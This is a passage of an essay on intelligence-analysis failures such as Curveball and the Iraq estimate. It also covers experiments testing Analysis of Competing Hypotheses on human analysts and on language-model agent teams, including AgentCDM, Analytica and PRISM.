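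Confidence about one kind of weapon also raised confidence about another. A senior analyst recalled that he and other chemical weapons analysts had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little left. One informant, Curveball, changed their minds with his reports about biological weapons. He had not described a chemical weapons programme, but a country hiding one kind of weapon seemed likely to be hiding the other.

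The estimate went from first instructions to printing in about three weeks, and the officials in charge began by taking language from existing papers. They did not send the draft to outside experts. The vice chairman of the council that produced the estimate told the Senate Intelligence Committee that outsiders would have been "an amen chorus".

### What happened to dissent

The estimate did include some dissent. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy rejected the argument about the tubes but still accepted the conclusion, partly because of reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. Those reports turned out to be based on forged documents. A count of agencies would have shown a large majority for the conclusion, but not that the nuclear experts had rejected its main evidence.

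Other objections were slow to reach senior officials. Analysts had argued about the tubes since the spring of 2001, but George Tenet, who headed both the CIA and the wider intelligence community, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he learned of the dispute only in September 2002. The committee found that the agencies had ways to challenge their assumptions, such as appointing a devil's advocate, but did not use them on this question.

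Doubts about Curveball weakened as they moved up the CIA. At a heated meeting in December 2002, a manager from the branch that dealt with German intelligence argued that the agency should not rely on Curveball because nobody had properly checked him. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed and technically accurate. The official who had called the meeting relied on the analyst and played down the doubts in his written summary.

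The manager's superior said he then warned Tenet and Tenet's deputy before Powell's speech, but Tenet denied it and the deputy remembered no such warning. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, Powell says Tenet and senior aides assured him the intelligence on mobile laboratories was "solid".

Dissent could also damage an analyst's career. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability. At least one raised these doubts in Iraq after the invasion, so what happened to that analyst can't explain the original mistake, though it may help explain why the CIA took until May 2004 to withdraw Curveball's reports.

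### A programme that asked for signs of attack

The way an agency words its questions can also produce a false pattern. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that those instructing intelligence collectors assumed Iraq had banned weapons and asked about their extent and location, not whether they existed. Analysts and collectors tended to dismiss informants who denied that Iraq had weapons programmes as lying or uninformed.

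The Soviet programme RYAN, named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, took this further. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence ordered officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise attack. In February 1983 the KGB told its London office to watch for, among other signs, lit windows and unusual numbers of cars at government buildings, and changes in the price of donated blood, although British donors gave blood for free.

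These instructions became public through Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. By his account, his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming, but they reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow grew concerned at the reports and asked for more.

A long list of signs will produce alarms even in peacetime. If a list has 100 independent signs and each appears by chance in 2% of weeks, an office will see at least one sign in 87% of weeks. The reports are useful only if Moscow knows how often the signs appear when nobody is planning an attack.

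RYAN and its instructions are well documented, but historians dispute how much Soviet leaders feared an attack. The dispute centres on November 1983, when NATO's exercise Able Archer 83 rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. The CIA judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war, but a US presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the danger had been serious. In 2020 the historian Simon Miles argued that the war scare was largely a myth. Much of what is known about the London officers' private doubts comes from Gordievsky alone. RYAN is therefore better evidence that a reporting system can encourage false alarms than that Soviet leaders believed them.

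### Links that the agencies missed

An agency could avoid many of these mistakes by demanding more evidence before it connected facts, but it would then risk missing real connections. The attacks of 11 September 2001 succeeded partly because US agencies failed to connect facts that belonged together.

The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report described several such failures. In early 2000 the CIA learned that one suspected al-Qaeda member, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a US visa and that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The agency did not get them onto the government's watchlist until late August 2001, and both took part in the hijackings. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that followers of Osama bin Laden might be training at American flight schools. The agents who arrested the flight student Zacarias Moussaoui in Minnesota the following month had not seen this warning.

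In these cases, different people had different pieces of information and nobody combined them, so sharing more documents before the attacks would have helped. On Iraq, many analysts knew what their colleagues thought, and most of them agreed. Sharing more conclusions could have made matters worse, although the Army's rocket analysts badly needed a document that another agency already had.

The first failure may have contributed to the second. The Senate Intelligence Committee thought that criticism of the agencies for failing to "connect the dots" before the attacks had probably strengthened their bias on Iraq. But the criticism cannot have started that bias, because the agencies had begun to raise their estimates in 2000 on the basis of Curveball's reports, and the CIA had linked the tubes to centrifuges months before the attacks.

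### How far can the inquiries be trusted?

Investigators who know the outcome can easily overestimate how clear the warning signs were. The Senate committee's staff tried to set aside what searchers had found in Iraq until they had analysed the earlier intelligence, but they still knew that the weapons had not been found. The committee also acknowledged that analysts can be wrong after careful work or right after careless work, so a wrong conclusion alone does not prove that the work was poor.

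Hindsight affects some of the criticisms more than others. An Army analyst could have looked up the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket in 2001, whatever the tubes turned out to be for. It is harder to say that officials at the December meeting should have known which colleague to believe, since one knew how the informant had behaved and the other knew his reports in detail.

Another objection is that inquiries usually study failures. Suppose analysts build on earlier estimates in 80% of their assessments, right or wrong. About 80% of failures would then show this layering even if it did no harm. Finding out whether layering causes errors would require counting how often it occurs in successful assessments too. The Silberman-Robb commission did examine some successes, including the discovery of Libya's weapons programmes, but a few chosen cases cannot show how common layering is in successful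 assessments overall.

The dispute over the tubes is a slightly better comparison, because several agencies examined the same object. The Department of Energy compared the tubes with a known rocket and got the right answer, while the CIA turned down a chance to make a similar comparison. This is still only one case, and people study it because the majority was wrong.

### Was it groupthink?

The Senate Intelligence Committee blamed "group think", the psychologist Irving Janis's term for poor decisions by a group whose members try to match what they take to be its consensus. The political scientist Robert Jervis doubted this explanation because Janis had studied small groups whose members met often and valued their unity. The judgement on Iraq came from many large agencies, which argued fiercely about the tubes. Foreign intelligence services that took no part in those discussions also suspected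 Iraq.

Jervis thought the belief followed quite plausibly from Saddam Hussein's past behaviour. Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991 and had repeatedly misled inspectors since. He thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have led them to the opposite conclusion.

The Department of Energy's position supports him, since its experts rejected the main evidence and still believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. But the State Department's bureau knew the same history and did not find the case convincing. Social pressure may also have weakened some objections. A Department of Energy analyst who took part in the meetings on the estimate later said that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq wasn't rebuilding its programme, though the analyst also said there had been no political pressure.

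The distinction matters for agent teams because the two explanations call for different remedies. Having agents work separately should help if they agree because they copy one another. But agents that all start with the same plausible assumption may reach the same false conclusion even when they work separately.

### Human analysts and agents compared

Most of these human failures have a rough counterpart in experiments with language models, but the causes can differ. An analyst who objects may lose a post or a promotion, a risk that agents don't face. But the agents in a team may all be copies of one model, without the differences in training and experience found among analysts at different agencies.

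| Human failure | Nearest measurement in models | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| One informant looked like several | Wrong peers overturned 63% of right answers when they all agreed (Qu and colleagues) | The peers gave no reasons or sources; Curveball gave detailed descriptions |
| Estimates rested on earlier estimates | A planted falsehood reached every agent in five of six software frameworks (Xie and colleagues) | The experimenters supplied the error; analysts produced their own |
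| Analysts explained away contrary evidence | GPT-5.2 rated suggestive timing almost as highly as direct proof (Mai and colleagues) | The model's rating fell sharply when a fact contradicted the link |
| Objections had little effect | One dissenter left average conformity almost unchanged, at about 14% (Soffer and colleagues) | Agents have no careers to protect |
| RYAN officers reported signs they did not believe | Models that followed a unanimous group did not become more confident (Qu and colleagues) | The officers were obeying superiors; the models were answering quiz questions |
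| Agencies shared a starting assumption | Five copies of GPT-4o gave the same first answer to 79% of questions (Hao and colleagues) | Copies of one model share far more than an assumption, so their agreement may prove even less |

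## Do structured analytic techniques make human analysts more accurate?

A structured analytic technique is a written procedure meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. A 2004 reform law, passed after intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq, requires US intelligence agencies to use such techniques. There is little evidence that they make analysts more accurate. In most experiments, people who used the best-known technique, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), did no better than people who used none. Averaging several analysts' separate estimates helped more.

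### How ACH works

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed ACH to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. His own account, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls it "a surprisingly effective, proven process". It has eight steps:

1. List all the possible explanations.
2. List the evidence that bears on them.
3. Draw a table with the explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, and rate how consistent each item is with each explanation.
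4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the explanations apart.
5. Add up the inconsistent ratings in each column. The explanation with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future events that would support or undermine them.

An analyst on the port case might have one column for "the two companies have the same owner" and another for "they are unrelated clients of the same registration agent". The shared address fits both explanations, so the analyst should remove it at step 4. ACH could stop a spurious link early this way, but only if someone thinks of the innocent explanation.

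### What the scoring rule leaves out

Ratings usually run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), but only the negative ones count towards the total. If "unrelated clients" is rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 on five pieces of evidence, and "same owner" is rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, the totals are −2 and −1. ACH therefore ranks "same owner" higher, even though four of the five pieces of evidence are highly consistent with "unrelated clients".

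A Bayesian calculation can give the opposite answer. It needs the chance of seeing each item if an explanation is true, so suppose the ratings stand for these chances:

| Rating | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing the evidence | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |

If the items are independent, the chance of seeing all five is the product of their separate chances. For "unrelated clients" it is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 0.066. For "same owner" it is 0.5³ × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.026. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 2.5 to 1 that the companies are unrelated, and ACH has produced a spurious link.

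ACH's rule works best when contrary evidence is almost decisive. If a rating of −2 meant a 1% chance instead of 10%, the odds would be 4 to 1 in favour of a common owner, and ACH would be right. The rule may come from the philosopher Karl Popper's point that a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. But intelligence questions usually concern particular events, and one piece of evidence rarely rules out an explanation.

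ACH also does not define "consistent", so people who agree about the evidence can reach different conclusions. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against explanation A and three count more strongly against explanation B. They differ only in how readily they rate an item −2.

| How readily the analyst gives −2 | Total for A | Total for B | More likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
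| Readily | −5 | −6 | A |
| Sometimes | −5 | −5 | Tie |
| Rarely | −5 | −3 | B |

Organisations also interpret ACH differently. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes a British defence manual's version, in which analysts score how likely each item of evidence would be if the explanation were true, then add up all the scores. This version keeps the supporting evidence that Heuer's rule discards.

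ACH has two further gaps that matter to anyone looking for hidden links. It has no step for base rates, so an explanation that is true of one pair in a thousand starts out equal to one that is true of nearly all pairs. It also gives no guidance on overlapping evidence. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports an experiment in which ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. ACH would therefore let an analyst count Curveball twice by entering two of his reports as separate rows.

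### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The most detailed test of ACH involved 50 trainee analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to take a half-day ACH course before the test and use the method in it. The others worked however they liked and took the course afterwards.

The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the Acanda made up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. They also knew how common twelve features were in each tribe, such as having a job or wearing traditional clothing, and which of the features the man had. If the features are independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities are 8% for the Acanda, 15% for the Bango, 46% for the Conda and 31% for the Dengo.

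| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the features | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant. Both groups did only slightly better than random numbers, which would have an average error of 0.33. With 25 people in each group, the experiment had only about a 40% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation). The results therefore give no sign that ACH improved accuracy and only weak evidence that it did harm.

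Analysts who used ACH were much better at judging which features were useful for identifying the man's tribe, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate. Among analysts without ACH, those who judged usefulness well tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42), but among ACH users there was almost no such relationship (−0.10). The researchers suggest that ACH draws attention to each item of evidence in turn, but then combines the items too crudely for analysts to benefit from knowing which ones are useful. They had not expected this result and want the test repeated.

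The neglect of population shares is more worrying. The man's features fit the Acanda about as well as the Conda, so an analyst who ignored the tribes' sizes would give each roughly a one-in-three chance. But there are six Conda for every Acanda, so the right answers are 46% for the Conda and 8% for the Acanda. An investigator faces the same problem when a suspicious pattern fits both a secret tie and a coincidence, and coincidences are far more common.

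Few of the trained analysts followed ACH as written. Dhami and colleagues found that 5 of the 25 relied only on inconsistent evidence, while 19 also counted supporting evidence. Nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own revised table. The experiment shows how newly trained analysts use ACH, not what would happen if they followed every rule. Because ACH's scoring has flaws, ignoring part of it may have helped them.

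The researchers published the results in two papers, one in 2018 on the probabilities and one in 2019 on the analysts' written work. Both papers concern the same 50 people, so citing them as two independent experiments repeats the mistake that analysts made with Curveball's reports.

### Correcting and averaging the answers

The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, since the man belonged to exactly one tribe. When most people judge several possibilities one by one, their probabilities add up to more than 100%. When the same analysts judged only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two answers added up to nearly 100%. An investigator who separately rates five possible owners of the port companies could likewise give probabilities that total far more than 100%.

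The total is easy to correct afterwards. If an analyst gives probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the sum is 120%, and subtracting five points from each brings it to 100%. This adjustment reduced the analysts' average error by 35%. It also removed nearly all of the difference between the two groups, because the ACH users' totals had exceeded 100% by more.

The researchers then averaged all 50 analysts' adjusted answers, which brought the total reduction to 61%. Most of the benefit from averaging came with the first three analysts. The table compares these results with simple alternatives, including two that follow directly from the published right answers.

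| Estimate | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
| Analysts' original answers | 0.23 |
| Analysts' answers adjusted to total 100% | 0.15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 0.14 |
| The tribes' population shares, copied from the question | 0.10 |
| Adjusted answers averaged over all 50 analysts | 0.09 |

Even after the adjustment, a typical analyst did slightly worse than giving every tribe 25% would have. The average of all 50 did about as well as copying the population shares and ignoring the twelve features. Neither shortcut would identify the right tribe, since the first ranks all four equally and the second puts the Dengo first. Still, the comparison shows that the analysts used little of the available information.

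The researchers warn against reading too much into the gain from averaging, because averaging improved random numbers by a similar amount. Averaging pulls extreme answers towards the middle, and in this task the middle was not far from the truth. But averaging also brought the analysts' ranking of the tribes closer to the right order, which it did not do for random numbers. The group therefore had some real knowledge that was hard to see in any one person's answers.

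In the experiment with correlated clues, participants judged the probabilities before and after using ACH. According to Karvetski and Mandel, the averaged judgements were more accurate before ACH than after, and the gap was wider for larger groups. This may be because ACH led people to make the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

Organisations can also adjust new forecasts for biases found in past ones. Mandel and Barnes reported in 2014 that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were too cautious, and that making the stated probabilities more extreme removed much of this bias. This correction is safe only with a record of how earlier forecasts turned out, because it would make an overconfident team's forecasts worse.

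### Does ACH reduce confirmation bias?

ACH could be worth using for its original purpose, reducing confirmation bias, even if it did not improve probability estimates. Lehner and Adelman tested whether it reduces this bias in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, a study of 24 people. ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among experienced analysts, who had shown less bias to begin with. It did not seem to make either group more willing to switch to another explanation.

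Larger experiments have not found a benefit either. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), 191 law students judged a criminal case with or without ACH. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect and gave more weight to evidence of innocence, so there was little bias for ACH to correct. Only about a third of the students trained in ACH said they had used its table.

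Another experiment tested the version of ACH that the UK Cabinet Office teaches to British intelligence agencies, using a scenario adapted from the pre-war intelligence on Iraq. ACH did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. But the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so a modest benefit remains possible.

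Analysts may also be less biased than the designers of ACH assumed. In a test of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, about 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied only on supporting evidence and 15% only on contrary evidence. The last group came closest to following Heuer's rule, but only a third of its members responded properly when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with 98% of those who weighed both sides.

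Even the layout of the table may affect how people use evidence. In an experiment with 161 people at a British university, most of those who saw the explanations in columns, as ACH recommends, relied on supporting evidence alone, while most of those who saw them in rows did not. Nearly all the participants were students, and each task had only two explanations, so it is too early to redesign every table on this basis.

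In the tribes experiment, the analysts had exact percentages and could assume that the captured man had told the truth. Real investigators seldom have such clear and reliable information, so Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases with less certain evidence. In each case, a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. A background check described one of the two possibilities as "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants made claims that came with standard intelligence grades for reliability.

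The cases had no known right answers, so the experiment tested whether people's judgements were consistent. ACH users were no better than non-users at making their probabilities add up to 100% or at updating them as Bayes' theorem requires. The cases also came in mirrored pairs, with the roles of gang member and street artist reversed. The two answers to a pair should have matched, but they differed by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without it. This difference between the groups was just short of statistical significance.

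ACH users also gave weight to worthless claims. A claim that a participant considered as likely to be false as true should not favour either explanation. On average, such a claim still moved the ACH scores towards what it asserted, by about a third as much as a claim the participant considered certain. An investigator could therefore build up a convincing score for a hidden link by collecting enough rumours about it.

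### The case for the techniques

Some evidence suggests that structured techniques can make analysts more accurate. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, cites two experiments at military intelligence centres. Structured hypothesis testing made analysts markedly more accurate in one experiment and had little effect in the other.

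A flexible procedure may also work better than a fixed sequence. One experiment compared unaided reasoning, a technique with steps in a set order, and a flexible web-based method called TRACE. People who used TRACE produced the best reasoning, although a well-argued report can still reach the wrong conclusion.

Defenders add that the techniques are meant to do more than improve accuracy. A table of evidence lets a colleague see which explanations an analyst considered and challenge individual ratings. Heuer recommends ACH for controversial issues partly because it leaves "an audit trail". In the tribes experiment, however, more than a third of the ACH users reached conclusions that did not follow from their tables, so a table does not always show how an analyst reasoned. A reviewer who noticed the mismatch could still ask about it, but the experiments on ACH described here did not test how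 much such a review would help.

Artner and colleagues also object that most experiments test people working alone, whereas agencies intend the techniques for groups. The tasks are also artificial, since real analysts rarely receive exact percentages and often have to work out the possible explanations themselves. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. This argument is reasonable for the scoring rule, but less so for the first step of ACH, which is to list the possible explanations. The tribes experiment supplied all four explanations, so it could not show whether ACH helps people think of one they would otherwise have missed. In a search for hidden links, remembering to include coincidence as an explanation may be the most valuable step.

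RAND's review of 63 finished intelligence reports gives some support to this idea. Structured techniques were visible in 6 of 29 CIA assessments, 4 of 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council, which produces estimates for all the agencies, and 8 of 20 other papers from the CIA and the DIA. The reports that used them generally covered a wider range of outcomes. Most of the others assumed current trends would continue.

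The review did not check whether any of the reports turned out to be right. Many of the reports that visibly used a technique used alternative scenarios, which by design produce more than one outcome. These reports also dealt mainly with future developments, such as a country's political stability. The review therefore offers little guidance on factual questions such as who owns a company.

Many analysts told RAND that the techniques were too slow for urgent work, while supporters said that using them early could save editing time later.

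### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Some techniques rely on disagreement instead of a scoring table. A devil's advocate, for example, is assigned to argue against the group's view. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticised the agencies for not using one on Iraq. But Artner and colleagues report that devil's advocacy does not necessarily lead people to re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes makes them more confident in the view they already preferred. A group may feel that it has tested its conclusion simply because it has heard an objection.

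A 2001 paper by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues compares devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. One reason to expect a difference is that a sincere objection is itself evidence. Suppose an experienced analyst objects to 60% of false links and 20% of true ones. An objection then triples the odds that the link is false, even before the analyst explains it. A devil's advocate objects to every link, so only the arguments and evidence behind the objection can change the odds.

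An assigned critic can still be useful by finding new evidence. If the CIA had assigned someone to argue that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets, that person might have looked up the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. The Department of Energy's experts had already done so, and their dissent carried extra weight because they believed what they were saying.

Readers therefore need to know whether analysts really disagree or have only taken sides for an exercise. One CIA paper in RAND's sample set out two opposing views of a country's political future, written by a "Team A" and a "Team B", without explaining which was the case.

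## What happens when language model agents use these techniques on open sources?

In published experiments, language models usually answered more questions correctly when they followed a structured procedure. A prompt modelled on ACH raised accuracy by about two percentage points, and systems that also had extra training or did more searching had larger gains. These experiments provide much less evidence about spurious links, because most of their questions have a right answer to find, and a system that always names somebody can still get a perfect score.

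### Use by agencies and private analysts

Intelligence agencies publish little about how they use AI, but they have become keener on it. *AI The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint report by the American think tank SCSP and the Australian think tank ASPI, described both countries' agencies as cautious about deploying it. By the summer of 2026, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, was saying that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach, according to *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In September, the National Security Agency's cybersecurity chief expected AI to finish tasks that take days or weeks "much faster", according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

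Neither statement shows that teams of agents draw conclusions from public material. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use an unclassified system for analysing news, satellite images and commercial data. The system made headlines in November 2026 because hackers broke into it, but ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA's Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026) does not mention agents doing the analysis. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, an investigation by a campaign group, concludes that agencies' AI can "likely" map relationships between people, but that they use it almost entirely in secret. *Software-Defined Intelligence*, by the former CIA analyst Schlickenmaier in the CIA's own journal, warns that the agencies risk becoming obsolete unless they change how they work, which suggests that AI had not yet transformed ordinary analysis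 there.

Private analysts are more open about using AI. Grey Dynamics, a private intelligence firm, says in a newsletter, *Your AI Is Not an Analyst*, that it uses AI every day. It recommends AI for sorting incoming reports and translating, but tells readers not to hand over their analytical judgement to a chatbot.

### One analyst's team of agents

Robin Dimyanoglu, who writes the Predictive Defense blog, tried to hand that judgement to a team of agents. Structured techniques take trained people a long time, and private companies rarely have that time. *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?* (Dimyanoglu, 2026) describes a weekend project to build a team that would apply the techniques by itself.

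| Agent | Job |
|---|---|
| Interviewer | Asks the client what they need to know and why, then splits the question into smaller ones |
| Collection planner | Chooses sources from a list with trust scores and decides what to look for |
| Collector | Copies out relevant passages word for word, without interpreting them |
| Coordinator | Chooses which techniques suit the question |
| Analysts | Propose scenarios, try to refute them, weigh the evidence and check assumptions |
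| Reporter | Writes a report that takes a clear position |

The collector must not be told what conclusion the team is working towards. In the port case, the planner could ask it for every company registered at a certain address, but could not tell it that the team suspected two of them had the same owner. Before the Iraq war, officials did the opposite when they asked collectors where the weapons were. The planner also had to use a range of sources, and each source's trust score stayed with its material until the final analysis.

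The team did not work, by Dimyanoglu's own account. The rule about the collector also had a flaw, which may or may not have contributed to the failure. Analysts who noticed a gap could ask the collector for more material, and a request for proof that two directors met would reveal their theory to it.

This is one person's report on one weekend's work, so it can't show how often such teams fail or whether a better-built one would succeed. Dimyanoglu designed the team to guard against confirmation bias from the start, but it still did not work.

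### Weighing rival answers

In *AgentCDM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of ACH on a group of agents. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU (general exam questions), MMLU-Pro (a harder version with up to ten options) and ARC-Challenge (school science). Agents answered each question separately. Another agent, the decider, then read all their answers and gave the final one.

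The researchers compared several ways of deciding. A plain decider just gave its verdict. A decider with the ACH prompt listed the rival answers, put the arguments in a table, marked each as consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant, and preferred the answer with the least evidence against it. It then had to challenge its own conclusion before reporting it. The researchers also trained a small model, AgentCDM, to decide this way. The results table gives average accuracy when five models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4, supplied the first answers.

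| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 69.2% | 47.9% | 80.6% |
| Vote for the most common answer | 69.4% | 47.9% | 80.4% |
| Plain decider | 68.9% | 48.6% | 79.9% |
| Decider with ACH prompt | 72.8% | 48.0% | 82.9% |
| Small reasoning model with ACH prompt | 78.0% | 58.0% | 87.6% |
| AgentCDM | 78.8% | 65.2% | 88.4% |

(These averages come from the scores for each model. The paper's own averages for the vote and the plain decider appear to be in the wrong columns.)

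The fairest test of ACH is the comparison with the plain decider, since both read the same answers and neither had special training. The ACH prompt scored 3.9 points higher than the plain decider on MMLU and 3.0 higher on ARC-Challenge, but 0.6 lower on MMLU-Pro, the hardest set. GPT-4, the strongest of the five models, did worse with the ACH prompt on two of the three sets. On MMLU-Pro, its accuracy was 71.2% as a plain decider and 64.2% with the ACH prompt. This result from one old model doesn't show that ACH generally lowers the accuracy of strong models, but it is a reason to test the prompt again on current ones.

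Part of the gain may also come from extra writing. A model that fills in a table, reviews it and challenges its own conclusion writes far more before answering than one that only gives a verdict, and models often answer better when they reason at length. The comparison does not hold the amount of reasoning equal. A better control would instruct the plain decider to reason for just as long, using any method.

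AgentCDM's much larger gain has other likely causes. On MMLU-Pro, Mistral 7B alone was right 32.5% of the time, while AgentCDM was right 61.8% of the time when given Mistral's answers and 71.0% when given GPT-4's. Its accuracy depended surprisingly little on the quality of the answers it read, which suggests that it often worked out the answer itself. The untrained reasoning model in the table, of about the same size, came close to it on two of the three sets. Training had rewarded AgentCDM for right answers as well as for following ACH.

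The reward for following ACH was crude. In the first stage of training, a program checked whether the model's reasoning matched the expected pattern of steps. In the second, it measured how closely the text resembled the ACH instructions. Neither check tested whether the model rated the evidence sensibly or whether its answer followed from its table.

A version with only the first stage, which demanded strict ACH, did worse than a plain prompt on all three sets (68.1% against 72.6% on MMLU). Zhao and colleagues conclude that following the procedure rigidly hurts performance on new questions. Ignoring part of ACH may also have helped the trainee analysts in the tribes experiment.

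### Splitting a claim into parts

Another approach is to break a claim into smaller ones that are easier to check. Cheng, Richardson and Chin (2026), in *Analytica*, built a system in which one agent divides a claim into a tree of sub-claims, usually with about ten at the ends of the branches. Other agents research those and score each from 0 (false) to 1 (true). A further agent works back up the tree, combining the scores with the formula

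*p* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*p*₁ + *β*₂*p*₂ + …

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the scores of the sub-claims. The model chooses the weights *β*₁, *β*₂ and so on, and the constant *β*₀ cannot exceed 0.1 in either direction.

Averaging many scores cancels random errors. Suppose ten sub-claims each have a weight of 0.1 and each score is typically off by 0.2. If the errors are independent, the combined score is typically off by 0.06. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because several agents relied on the same article, the combined score is typically off by 0.15, and adding more sub-claims barely reduces the error. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee independent sub-claims.

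A weighted sum also handles innocent explanations badly. Take the claim that two port companies have the same owner, with these scores:

| Sub-claim | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| They share an address | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| They registered in the same week | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| They share a phone number | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The address is not a registration agent's | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

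The total is 0.7, so the claim looks likely. Yet a registration agent that files papers in batches and gives its own phone number would explain all three matches. The fourth finding should cancel the other three, but here it just adds nothing to the total. The language model agent that sets the weights reads the research first, so it could lower the other three weights, but that protection would depend on the agent's judgement rather than the formula.

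Cheng and colleagues also tried a rule that joins sub-claims with "and", "or" and "not". This rule can express such a cancellation, because one false part makes a whole "and" statement false. But it was more sensitive than the weighted sum to errors in the scores, and less accurate on their test (57.6% against 65.6%).

That test had 736 questions about events after June 2024, the end of the model's training data. Of these, 223 came from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes such as elections. The other 513 were about whether to bet on a rise or fall in a share, index or other asset over one year. All the systems used OpenAI's o3 model and could search only material published before the cutoff.

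| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with web search | 53.9% | $0.02 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 60.2% | $0.28 |
| Forest of Thoughts | 60.7% | $0.55 |
| Analytica with web search | 65.6% | $0.26 |
| One agent that also writes code | 62.0% | $0.07 |
| Analytica with such agents | 70.1% | $1.36 |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 63.0% | $4.02 |
| Analytica with Deep Research | 71.1% | $14.10 |

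The way Analytica divides the work seems to improve accuracy beyond what spending more on computation would achieve. Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning about the whole question and keeps the most promising, cost about the same as Analytica with web search and was right 5.4 percentage points less often. Forest of Thoughts, which combines several such trees, cost twice as much as Analytica and also did worse. Most of Analytica's improvement comes from the division itself, because accuracy was already 63.2% when the model combined the findings in its own way, without the formula.

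The gains in the lower half of the table are harder to interpret because Analytica cost 19 times as much as a single agent that writes code, and 3.5 times as much as Deep Research. Running Deep Research three times and averaging the results would have been a natural comparison, since simple voting has often matched more elaborate methods.

The average also combines two kinds of question with very different results. Indices usually rise over a year, and the baselines include random guessing but not always betting on a rise. The prediction-market questions are closer to open-source analysis. On those, Analytica with web search scored 48.9%, barely above the 46.2% for random guessing. Deep Research scored 46.6% alone and 63.7% within Analytica. So the technique may help most on this kind of question, provided that the agents it uses are good at research.

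### Tests that always have a culprit

The test closest to a criminal investigation uses murder mysteries. In *Make LLMs See Like Investigators, Not Just Think More*, Lee, Kang and Shin (2026) gave ten models short stories and asked them to identify the murderer from a list of suspects. Their framework, PRISM, applies methods from criminal investigation and intelligence analysis. It did better than general-purpose reasoning strategies with every model, large or small.

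Lee and colleagues then removed parts of PRISM to see which mattered. Filtering out irrelevant information helped, and the stage that structures the hypotheses accounted for 89% of the improvement beyond that. The researchers conclude that telling a model what to analyse works better than making it follow more lines of reasoning. This is some evidence that the improvement comes from the technique rather than from extra computation, but it isn't conclusive, because removing a stage also removes the reasoning that the model does in it.

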